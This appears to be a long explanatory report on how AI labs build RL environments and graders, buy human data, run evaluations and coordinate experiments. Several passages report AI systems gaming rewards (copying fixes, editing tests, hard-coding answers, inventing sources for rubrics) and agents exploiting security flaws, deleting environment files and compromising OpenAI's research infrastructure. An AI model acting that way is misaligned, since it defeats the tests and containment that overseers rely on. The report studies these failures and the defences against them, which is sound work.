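The programmer's original test passes only if the shares are $3.34, $3.33 and $3.33, in that order. But the task description doesn't specify who pays the extra cent, so this test would reject a correct solution that charges it to the last customer. Checking only that the shares add up to $10.00 would accept a function that charges one customer the whole bill. A better test tries many different amounts and numbers of customers, and checks each time that the shares add up to the exact total and that no two differ by more than a cent.

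Reflection used AI agents to look for both kinds of mistake. One agent tried to write a reasonable solution that the tests would reject. Another listed the task's requirements before seeing the tests, then tried to write an incomplete solution that the tests would accept.

The engineer also has to confirm that the task is solvable. The programmer's fix should pass and the unchanged code should fail. For tasks that involve typing commands into a terminal, Reflection ran each check five times, because an unreliable test can give different results for the same work. It also discarded tasks that a strong model never solved in a set number of attempts, which removes impossible tasks but probably some very hard ones too.

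A model may also get the reward without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. In the billing example, it could copy the fix from the repository's later history, edit the tests, or write code that gives the right answer only for $10.00. Reflection deleted the later history and tested each solution in a separate environment that the model couldn't alter. It also gave an adversarial agent a list of known tricks and removed every terminal task that the agent managed to cheat on.

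Models sometimes attack their environment. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes agents that exploited recently disclosed security flaws and obtained answers from a server that distributes software packages. Others deleted files that their environment needed to run. Building environments therefore involves computer security as well as programming and task writing.

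Doing all this by hand for thousands of repositories would take too many people, so DeepSeek divides the work among agents. One chooses a starting point and designs the task, another builds the environment, and several others attempt the task. An inspector reviews the environment and the attempts, a repair agent fixes any faults, and the task is then checked again. DeepSeek also trains its model to build better tasks by rewarding it when they are difficult and correct.

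People still have to check the automated reviews. At Reflection, human experts compared these reviews with their own judgements and found that some checks did not measure what their designers had intended. Some faults appeared only after the team had made a whole batch of tasks. In one batch, the agent was supposed to work out what a program did by using it, but it could simply disassemble the program.

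### Why the success rate matters

RL methods commonly compare several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model attempts the billing task eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. Training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the successful attempts. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, and comparing them doesn't show which approach was better.

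The variance measures how much the rewards differ. If the success rate is *p*, the average reward is also *p*. A pass, with probability *p*, is 1 − *p* away from the average. A failure, with probability 1 − *p*, is *p* away from it. Therefore

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

This is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds, and largest when it succeeds half the time.

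| Success rate | Variance of the reward | Chance that eight attempts all get the same reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.02 | 85% |
| 25% | 0.19 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 6% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at AI labs and environment companies for Epoch AI's newsletter. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

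1 − 0.98⁶⁴ = 73%

so a lab can learn from very hard tasks if it can afford enough attempts. One person suggested dropping tasks once the model solves about 70% of attempts. The variance is still high at that point, so the reason is presumably that harder tasks have more left to teach.

A low success rate can also be misleading. Some of Reflection's web-search tasks depended on pages that its search tool couldn't open, so the model would have failed however well it searched. In other tasks the question accidentally revealed the answer, which made the model look better than it was.

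A lab also has to keep making new tasks, because existing ones become easier as the model improves. Beam reliably solved about 10% of its competitive programming problems at the start of training and about 70% by the end. One method of generating web-search questions was useful early in development, but most of its questions were too easy by the end of Beam's training.

### How graders fail

Tests are the most common graders for programming tasks, but details such as time limits can make them unfair. A limit that suits a fast language such as C++ may be impossible to meet in Python. Partly for this reason, Reflection allowed only 70% of its competitive programming tasks to use Python. Tests also miss some aspects of quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests even though some are much better designed.

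Answer matching compares the model's final answer with a stored one. It works well for mathematics, although the same number can be written in several ways. Reflection's first checker had trouble when a model wrote "sqrt(13)" in plain text instead of standard mathematical notation. In physics, a model that uses 9.81 m/s² for gravity gets a slightly different answer from one that uses 9.8. Reflection rewrote such questions to specify the constants, units and precision.

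A model can also guess the right answer, so Reflection removed yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and questions with very common answers, such as 0 or 1. Sometimes the stored answer was wrong. One warning sign was a weak model doing better on a question than a strong one, so the team removed questions where that happened.

Reports, spreadsheets and presentations rarely have one correct answer, so labs often grade them with a language model and a rubric, a scoring guide that lists what good work must include. Work may meet every criterion and still be useless. For example, if a rubric awards points for giving a source for every figure in a budget, a model could earn them by inventing sources.

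To find such weaknesses, Reflection had two AI graders assess the same document, one using the rubric and the other judging whether the document achieved its purpose. A disagreement could mean the rubric was at fault. Reflection also had models from a different family review its synthetic office tasks, because the agent that wrote them and the model that first checked them were from the same family and might share blind spots. Only about 42% passed this second review.

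Human judgement is useful for qualities that are hard to describe in a rubric, such as tone. But people disagree, may prefer an answer that merely sounds convincing, and are too slow to rate 100 million attempts. Developers often train a reward model to predict people's ratings and use it as the grader. Reflection used reward models based on human judgements, together with rubrics and automatic checks, to train Beam to be helpful and safe.

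On hard tasks, even a grader with a small error rate can give most of its rewards to wrong solutions. Suppose a model correctly solves a task in 2% of its attempts, and the grader accepts every correct solution but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 are correct, and the grader wrongly accepts 49 of the other 980. The grader is right about 95% of the time, but 71% of its rewards go to wrong solutions. This is one reason Reflection added a second check, which looked for cheating in software solutions that had already passed their tests, and updated it during training as the model found new ways to cheat.

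### Human data operations

Histories of this work usually start with OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used that reward model for reinforcement learning.

The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time, so the contractors' agreement beyond chance was

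(73 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 46%

of the maximum. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean careless work. The instructions may be unclear, or people may simply have different tastes. The staff who run such a project need to find out which it is before they rewrite the instructions or remove a contractor.

Labs now want help from specialists, and suppliers such as Mercor recruit them. Fortune (2026) describes the hiring process as an application, an interview with an AI system and a review by Mercor's staff. The contractors then use detailed rubrics to grade tasks such as drafting a legal brief. Some work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more.

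凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about these contractors, describes the experience of a writer under the pseudonym Katya. She signed a contract, agreed to install monitoring software, and joined several hundred people writing sample questions for a chatbot. For each question, they also wrote an ideal answer and a long list of criteria for a good answer. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. The managers referred to the lab only as "the client". Two days after Katya started, the project stopped without warning, and Mercor later cancelled it.

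On its website, Mercor claims an average rate of $86 an hour. Rates for rare specialists can be much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered a civil rights attorney $400 an hour. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* includes a question that a company gave to biologists with PhDs. They had to compare laboratory methods for testing how DNA variants affect gene activity, then recommend one for a budget under $50,000. The company paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer such questions. Each question took about two hours, so an answer cost about $200, excluding recruitment and review.

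Quality control is often harder than recruitment. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that finding experts was easier than managing them, keeping them motivated and making sure they didn't let a language model do the work. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on China's data industry, describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several subcontractors, by which point the price per item had fallen to 1.5 to 3 yuan. The first 5% of the data was carefully labelled and the rest was padding. A customer who inspected only the first delivery would have approved the order, so an audit needs to sample the whole order at random.

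The same article reports that Chinese labs now run ablations to test the data they buy, and permanently drop suppliers whose data is poor. Buying data therefore creates research work for the lab.

### How many environments, and what they cost

Recent reports give very different numbers of environments. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes 1,827 synthetic environments for general agents, as well as separate programming environments that DeepSeek built by searching through millions of code changes. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, describes more than 10,000 environments for software engineering alone.

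| Report | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 1,827 | Synthetic environments for general agents |
| *GLM-5* | Over 10,000 | Software engineering environments in nine programming languages |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | Over 100,000 | Software engineering environments in 12 programming languages |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Nearly 1 million | Tasks of all kinds for the main RL run |

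The numbers don't form a trend, because they count different things. A mathematics question may need no software, while a copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks. DeepSeek reports running millions of sandboxes (isolated copies of environments) simultaneously for V4.1, but many may have been copies of the same task.

Building environments where models learn to use websites and office software often takes a lot of routine programming. Labs outsource much of it because copying existing websites is slow, according to SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter. Barber and Denain cite prices of about $20,000 for a copy of a website and about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Individual tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000. A lab that wants to be the only customer pays four or five times as much.

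A million tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would cost between $200 million and $2 billion. That helps to explain why Reflection, which found suppliers' tasks good but expensive, developed its own software to generate them. But a cheap task can be poor value. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during RL, and a faulty task wastes that money. Mechanize has an interest in persuading labs to pay for quality, but the reasoning is sound if the estimate is roughly right.

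Total spending is very uncertain. *Feeding the machine*, an article from late 2025, says there are no good statistics but reports rough estimates that more than $10 billion a year is spent on training data, mostly by about five companies. The estimates come from investors and people in the industry, who may benefit if the market looks large. Sources disagree even on the revenue of Scale AI, a well-known supplier. SemiAnalysis puts its 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, while a Bloomberg report quoted in ddkang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* puts it at about $870 million.

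Spending on environments alone is smaller. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese labs together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that nobody has separated out the amount spent on environments.

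Barber and Denain expect computing to remain a far larger expense than environments, and they cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. ddkang's article, whose title seems to contradict this, compares the cost of all human data with the cost of the computing needed to train a model, whereas OpenAI's $19 billion also covers experiments. A lab could therefore spend more on human data than on its final training run and still spend most of its research budget on computing.

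### How much of the labour is outside the labs?

Mercor's accounts allow a rough estimate for one supplier. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, and it pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. If contractors earned Mercor's advertised average of $86 an hour, they worked

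$614 million × ⅔ ÷ $86 ≈ 4.8 million hours

in six months. That equals about 4,600 full-time jobs at 40 hours a week. About 91% of the revenue came from developers of general-purpose AI models, so perhaps 4,200 of those jobs were for such companies. OpenAI's entire staff was about 3,000 in mid-2025, though Mercor's contractors work for several labs, not just one.

The estimate depends heavily on the $86 average, which comes from Mercor's own advertising. If the true average were $60, the total would be about 6,600 full-time jobs. Mercor also says that about 30,000 people work on its platform each week. At $86, that would mean an average of about six hours per person per week, so counting contractors as full-time employees would greatly exaggerate the amount of labour.

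The size of a supplier's pool doesn't show how many people are working at any time. Surge AI, for example, has more than a million labellers and experts, according to Contrary Research. Some suppliers are also hiring permanent staff, such as Handshake AI, which employs about 800 full-time experts, 虎嗅网 reports. Mercor, a supplier of experts, has bought Deeptune, an environment company (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

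Labs do part of the work themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently brought substantially more of it in-house, which saves them the supplier's profit and keeps their plans confidential. Labs also employ data operations managers, who arrange the contracts for the work they buy and earn more than $300,000 a year, according to Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*.

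DeepSeek builds many of its coding tasks from public repositories and its employees' sessions with coding agents, and other agents do most of the construction. If a lab replaces purchased tasks with tasks made this way, agents using the lab's tokens and computing time do the work that a supplier's staff did before, and the lab's headcount may hardly change.

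## What does evaluation engineering inside a lab consist of?

The containers, hidden tests and graders that make up an RL environment can also measure a model without training it. Outsiders mostly see the scores that a company publishes with a new model. Lab staff also use scores to choose between datasets, check that a training run is healthy and decide whether a model is safe to release.

Labs need different methods for publishing a score and for guiding daily work. For a published score, a company may use whatever prompt and tools bring out the model's best performance. Staff who compare this week's checkpoint with last week's need identical conditions, even if other software would raise both scores. Faulty tests are a problem in both cases. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, are broken, and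 warns that such flaws can distort research priorities and safety decisions.

### Choosing the tests

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute used 11 tests to evaluate the base version of its earlier model, OLMo 2, and did not use four of them to make development decisions. For Olmo 3, it built a collection of 43 tests.

Ettinger and colleagues first grouped similar tests, using 23,000 scores from 70 outside models. Tests that rank the models in much the same order probably measure something similar. Software formed the groups, and the team then moved a few tests by hand so that each group had a single format. Someone who changed the code data could then look at the average of all the coding tests, which is less erratic than any one of them.

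Next, the team checked how large a model must be for each test to become useful. Some tests are too hard for small models, so the team used bits per byte for its small experiments. Others stop being useful for the best models, whose remaining errors are about as common as mistakes in the answer key.

The team also measured each test's signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is how much scores differ between models, and the noise is how much they fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints of one model, which should be almost equally good. If scores on one test differ by 20 points between models and by 1 point between neighbouring checkpoints, its ratio is 20. If the differences on another test are 4 points and 2 points, its ratio is 2, so the first test is a much better guide.

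For Olmo 3, the team measured noise across the last 50 checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model and signal across 10 outside models trained with similar amounts of computing. The team dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between favouring "yes" and "no". It removed CruxEval, which tests whether models can predict a program's output, from the coding average but still tracked it because it measures a distinct ability. For other tests, it replaced samples of 1,000 questions with the full set. *Signal and Noise* (2025) recommends repeating this analysis at each model size, because a test's signal-to-noise ratio can change as models grow.

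If developers repeatedly choose whatever scores best on the same tests, they can end up with a recipe that does well on those tests and little else. Ettinger and colleagues therefore held back four tests and did not run them on Olmo 3 until its release.

### Running the tests on every checkpoint

A checkpoint from the middle of a training run usually understates how good the model is, because the learning rate is still high. On the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, engineers could get a more accurate evaluation by lowering the learning rate to zero at regular intervals. This took too much compute for the 32-billion-parameter model, so they averaged the parameters of four checkpoints, saved 1,000 steps apart, and tested the averaged model.

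That run had more than 650,000 training steps. Testing it every 10,000 steps on all 43 tests would produce about 2,800 results, too many to collect by hand. An evaluation harness automates the work. It loads each checkpoint onto machines that can serve it, sends the questions, runs any code the model writes, applies the graders and saves the results where other teams can find them.

For agents, the harness also has to save a transcript, the full record of what the agent did, and check the outcome separately. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer it has booked a flight. The grader should check the database for the reservation, because the agent's message may be wrong.

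Testing agents takes a lot of computing infrastructure. If each of 500 tasks takes 20 minutes, running them one at a time takes almost a week, while running them all at once takes 20 minutes but needs 500 containers. Terminal-Bench (2025) is a test in which agents work by typing commands. Developers repeatedly told the project that they wanted to use thousands of cloud containers, so it built a new harness, Harbor, to make this possible. Infrastructure problems can keep even a large lab from running every task. According to Epoch AI, they led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini.

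The containers also have to keep the agent from reaching anything outside them, during both testing and training. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Until August 6, most of the GPU allocation for RL experiments on Astra-class models went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements.

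### How much of a difference is noise?

A test is a sample of the questions that its authors could have asked, so another sample would give a slightly different score. If a model answers 70% of 500 independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) = 0.020, or about 2 points

Suppose a new model scores 71%. Both scores are uncertain, so if each model had answered its own set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be

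√(2.05² + 2.05²) = 2.9 points

The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 5 points worse to 7 points better, so adopting the new recipe on this evidence would be little better than guessing.

A paired comparison is more precise because it uses the same questions for both models and compares the answers one by one. Suppose the new model correctly answers 30 questions that the old one got wrong, and gets 25 wrong that the old one answered correctly. The models have the same result on the other 445, so those questions don't affect the difference. The standard error is now

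√(30 + 25 − (30 − 25)² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 = 0.015, or 1.5 points

The paired standard error is about half as large, but it is still larger than a 1-point gain. To reduce it to half a point, the team would need about 4,400 questions, assuming the models keep disagreeing at the same rate. Without pairing, it would need 16,800 questions per model. Pairing helps most when two models tend to fail on the same questions, as two versions of one recipe often do. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish these paired differences and their standard errors.

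The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the 500 questions come in groups of five, each about a single passage, and a model always gets all five right or all five wrong. The test then has only 100 independent results, and the standard error of a 70% score is 4.6 points instead of 2. Real tests are rarely this extreme, but *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, reports that allowing for repeated answers to the same question can more than triple the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

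Models can also give different answers to the same question each time. Averaging several attempts reduces this second kind of noise, but it doesn't make up for having too few questions. Agents are especially variable because one early choice can change the rest of the attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports on 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models. Scores on the same tasks could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Setting the temperature to zero, which is meant to make a model always choose the most probable next token, did not eliminate the variation.

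### When the harness or the machines move the score

More questions and attempts don't help if the two models ran under different conditions. In 2026 Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official ones and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's cluster stopped a container as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the official system allowed short peaks above it.

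Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared runs of the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six different resource limits. Tripling the recommended limit cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%. The score barely changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

Removing the limit altogether reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4, because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models started by installing several large software packages, which used up all the memory under a strict limit before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less memory. The strict and unlimited versions therefore reward different abilities, and neither is obviously the right one.

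The information a model can access during a test can affect its score as much as memory can. Cursor examined transcripts from SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved, it had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. Scores fell sharply when Cursor hid the repositories' history and restricted internet access, though some of the drop may have come from losing legitimate documentation. Cursor competes with Anthropic, but its own model's score fell even more.

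| What changed | Test | Size of the effect | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and processor limits, from strict to none | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points | Anthropic |
| Memory, from the baseline to five times as much | SWE-bench | 1.5 points | Anthropic |
| Software that operates the agent | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking | Epoch AI |
| Type of connection to the model | tau-bench | 23 points, according to the developer MiniMax | Epoch AI |
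| Access to past fixes and the internet | SWE-bench Pro | 14 points for Opus 4.8 Max and 21 for Composer 2.5 | Cursor |

These are mostly large effects that people noticed and reported, so a typical change of settings probably matters less. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with 198 questions, and got scores from 74% to 80%, a range that chance alone could explain. Anthropic advises readers to doubt differences of less than 3 points between agents unless the settings are known to match.

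Serving errors are harder to spot because they can look like wrong answers. When Epoch AI ran open models through outside companies, some answers arrived empty or cut short, and some requests failed because the service was too busy. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to such companies, didn't give one of them the correct setting for how long the model should reason. New models had more of these problems than established ones. A lab can avoid some of them by testing on its own machines, but each checkpoint of a new design is also a new model, and the lab's serving software may not handle it correctly.

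Engineers can trace a changed score by rerunning an old checkpoint. Suppose a coding score on 500 tasks falls overnight from 70% to 66%, or 20 fewer tasks solved. An engineer reruns yesterday's checkpoint with today's software and machines. If it still scores about 70%, the likely cause is the new checkpoint or the way the harness loads it. If it also falls to about 66%, something else has changed. In that case, the engineer might read the transcripts and find that 30 containers ran out of memory, compared with none the day before. Restoring the old memory limit and rerunning the test would confirm the cause. Engineers can make these comparisons only if the lab has stored the prompt, software version, machine settings and transcripts with every score.

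The tests also need maintenance. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks for version 2.1, some because changes in outside software had stopped them from working properly. Several tasks that no model had solved turned out to be solvable. The Chinese lab Z.ai contributed to 11 of the fixes. According to Marten in *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study of memory limits, later ran the experiments used to set the limits for another version.

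### Testing before release

When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's safety and capability tests. According to the card for o3 and o4-mini, released in 2025, OpenAI tested the models' abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and determined that neither model reached the "High" risk threshold in any of the three areas.

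A test of dangerous abilities has to measure the most a model can do. A simple, fixed harness works well for comparing checkpoints but may make a model look safer than it is, so engineers also need to try better tools, prompts and settings. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for coding tests, where standard software is enough to compare models but measuring their full ability requires the leading products.

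Much of this testing now happens long before release. The early evidence about Astra's hacking ability, for example, changed where OpenAI's researchers could run the model. OpenAI has also begun to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

Labs also give models to outside testers. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding outside testing amid questions about the testers' independence and the state of the science. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems in October 2026. In its study of research speed that month, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.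 To support this kind of access, lab staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and check drafts for confidential information.

Governments can change the testing schedule at short notice. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September it wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). By mid-October it had dropped its objection to early British access, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A lab that had planned for both governments to test a model at the same time might have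 had to change its plans twice in a month.

System cards are a poor guide to how much staff time this work takes, because a test that took an afternoon can get as much space as one that took a month. The only signs are indirect, such as the many evaluation entries in the GPT-4 credits. Anthropic also credits its study of memory limits to "several teams" that work on evaluations for coding agents alone. Anthropic's job advertisement for pre-training mentions evening and weekend work during launches, which is one sign of deadlines.

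## How do experiments, decisions and coordination fill the rest?

Labs use test scores to decide what goes into their next model. A proposed improvement usually starts as a small experiment, and most proposals never reach the main training run. Before a proposal is included, staff have to find compute for it, check that it still helps in larger models and combine it with other teams' changes.

### From an idea to the main run

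Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two leaders of Google's Gemini project, described this process in an interview with the podcaster Patel. Researchers try many ideas at small scale and repeat the promising ones at medium scale. Ideas that still work go into larger experiments, and the team eventually adds a group of them to the final recipe.

Suppose a researcher has an idea for changing how information passes between a model's layers. The researcher trains a small model with and without the change and finds that it lowers the loss by 0.030. With 10 times as much compute the improvement is 0.020, and with 100 times as much it is 0.013. Each tenfold increase leaves about two-thirds of the benefit. If the main run uses 10,000 times as much compute as the first experiment, the expected improvement is

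0.030 × (2/3)⁴ = 0.006

This may be too small to justify the extra code. The estimate is also uncertain because it assumes the pattern continues far beyond the largest test.

Other ideas work only in large models. One AI researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. The method worked with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. If a lab drops every idea that fails in a small model, it could miss methods like this.

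Repeating experiments also removes most lucky results. Shazeer told Patel that even a brilliant idea has about a 2% chance of working. Suppose a lab tests 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are good, and each round of testing passes every good idea and 5% of the bad ones. After the first round, 20 good ideas and 49 bad ones remain. After the second, all 20 good ideas remain, but only about two bad ones.

| Compute per test, as a fraction of the main run | Ideas tested | Total compute, in main runs |
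|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 1/100 | 69 | 0.7 |
| 1/10 | 22 | 2.2 |

The 22 large tests need more compute than the 1,000 small ones. If the lab has enough compute for only 10 of them, it has to reject 12 ideas, at least 10 of which are good. Small tests can also use a lot of compute if there are enough of them. Dean suggested vetting 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale, which would take as much compute as 100 main runs if "scale" means compute.

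Researchers at Google present the results of small experiments, and colleagues may suggest combining a promising change with another, according to The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a transcript of a 2026 conversation with four Gemini leaders. The aim is to use a shared pool of research compute as effectively as possible. Before Gemini, Google had split its compute and best ideas among several teams that were each building large models. One of the leaders wrote a half-page memo arguing for a single project.

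The largest runs are too expensive to repeat, so Shazeer calls them "N = 1" experiments. When the results are surprising, the only option may be to gather experts to work out why. Labs can reduce the risk by doing test runs first. OpenAI did several large ones before the final run for GPT-4.5, according to the software company ZenML, and its research and systems teams designed the model together from the start. Reflection's engineers froze the code before launching Beam. A change that isn't ready by such a freeze may have to wait for the next model.

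### Why good changes can fail together

Two changes may correct the same fault and, together, overcorrect it. Suppose a model's final loss depends on the average size of its training updates, *x*:

loss = 2.00 + 0.01 × (*x* − 2)²

The updates are currently too small, with *x* = 1 and a loss of 2.01. One team develops an optimizer that doubles the size of the updates, and another develops a learning-rate schedule that does the same. Either change alone gives *x* = 2 and lowers the loss to 2.00. Together they give *x* = 4 and a loss of 2.04, which is worse than making no change.

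Changes can also conflict because they use the same resource. If a model uses 68 of a GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory, a change that needs 8 more will fit, and so will one that needs 7 more. Together they bring the total to 83 gigabytes, so the program crashes unless the engineers divide the model differently.

Ten candidate changes can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Testing every combination at a hundredth of the main run's compute would take about as much compute as ten main runs. It takes less compute to add a few changes at a time, then remove some if the combined model does worse than expected.

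Finding the cause gets harder as models grow. Shazeer gave two examples, a problem in the data and quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits) taken too far. Either may make the model only slightly worse, so engineers might not notice, and some bugs even improve the model.

Because of these difficulties, a team may prefer a simple change to a slightly better but more complicated one. In a podcast interview summarised in TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads pre-training for that model, describes a "budget of complexity" and a limit on how much research risk the team can accumulate. The researcher in the earlier example might propose a simpler version that lowers the loss by 0.005 instead of 0.006. An experiment can compare the two versions, but deciding whether the simplicity justifies the smaller improvement requires judgement about what colleagues will want to build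 on the code later.

### What researchers described in 2024

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes in more detail Epoch AI's hour-long interviews with eight researchers. The participants distinguished choosing a research direction, which senior people often do, from planning individual experiments. One participant tried to design each experiment with two distinct possible outcomes, so that the result would favour one hypothesis over another.

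Six of the eight participants stressed the importance of planning, though it seemed to take much less of their time than engineering and debugging. The engineering included building first working versions of ideas and making existing software faster or able to run at a larger scale. More senior participants did less of this work themselves because they managed others who did it.

Their estimates of how much engineering they did varied widely. One thought that an AI system able to implement and run well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save hours or days on a project lasting several months. A third put debugging at about 70% of coding time, counting all work after the code first fails. If that person spent half the week coding, debugging would take 35% of the week.

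The boundary between engineering and research is also unclear. An unexpected result may come from a bug or from a wrong hypothesis, and finding out which takes new hypotheses and experiments. Someone who spends three days on this could reasonably call it either debugging or analysis.

Only three participants worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs, and two were graduate students, so the interviews probably underrepresent the work of organising experiments. People who ran small experiments barely mentioned it, but the two who described it in detail found it a substantial part of the job. One of them kept a large spreadsheet of every planned experiment and when it should run.

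The interviews are also dated, because agents now do much of the coding that participants described. In Borgeaud's account from December 2025, more than a year later, much of the daily work was running and watching experiments, analysing data and collecting results. Borgeaud expected agents to speed this work up considerably.

### Coordination as observable work

Borgeaud estimated that 150 to 200 people worked on Gemini's pre-training each day, across data, models, infrastructure and evaluation. Even 150 people form 11,175 possible pairs. Most pairs never need to talk, but only because somebody has divided the work sensibly and keeps the teams informed.

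Much of this work involves shared code. When one team changes the training software, others need to review the change and check whether it affects their experiments. One of Forethought's interviewees warned that adding engineers can slow a project down, because they create more code for each other to review.

Allocating compute is also work, because researchers have to estimate how many chips an experiment needs and for how long, and someone has to rank their request against others. Another of Forethought's interviewees described a backlog of experiments waiting to run. A ranking can also suddenly become obsolete. After the July 2026 container shutdown at OpenAI, teams had to reorganise their work to suit a more restricted system.

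The growing number of experiments adds to this load, because someone has to decide what to do with the results. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

Handovers between shifts, such as the daily ones on Beam, take time, and so does working across offices. Gemini has large teams in London and California, eight hours apart, which its leaders describe as an obstacle to collaboration. An engineer in California who asks London a question at noon may not get an answer until the next day.

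Written updates can reduce the need for meetings, but people don't always write them. Six of Owen's participants discussed communication, most of it informal. Reports and documentation were often an afterthought. One participant had to catch up on messages because unanswered questions were delaying other projects.

OpenAI researchers are asking for technical help less often, both at office hours and in a main help channel, and this is the best evidence that coordination is changing. The evidence that agents caused the decline is partly anecdotal, though the timing is consistent with that explanation.

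OpenAI counted only the posts that start a conversation, so the decline may not match the amount of staff time saved. Suppose a channel receives 100 questions a week, of which 80 take 10 minutes each to answer and 20 take two hours each. If agents answer the 80 quick ones, posts fall by 80%, but the time people spend answering falls by only 25%, from about 53 hours to 40.

### Could AI teams do without this work?

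Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024. It asked them to imagine a lab where 30 AI copies of each employee worked 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much labour, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Most thought the time needed to run experiments would become the main constraint. They estimated that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast.

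They also estimated how much particular improvements would help. The first two columns of estimates below are for the experimental part of a project. The last column is for better allocation of people and compute, and three of its five answers are numbers or ranges for the whole project.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Better allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% faster | 15% faster | 20% faster |
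| 2 | 1.5 to 2 times as fast | Less than from fixing bugs | About the same as from fixing bugs |
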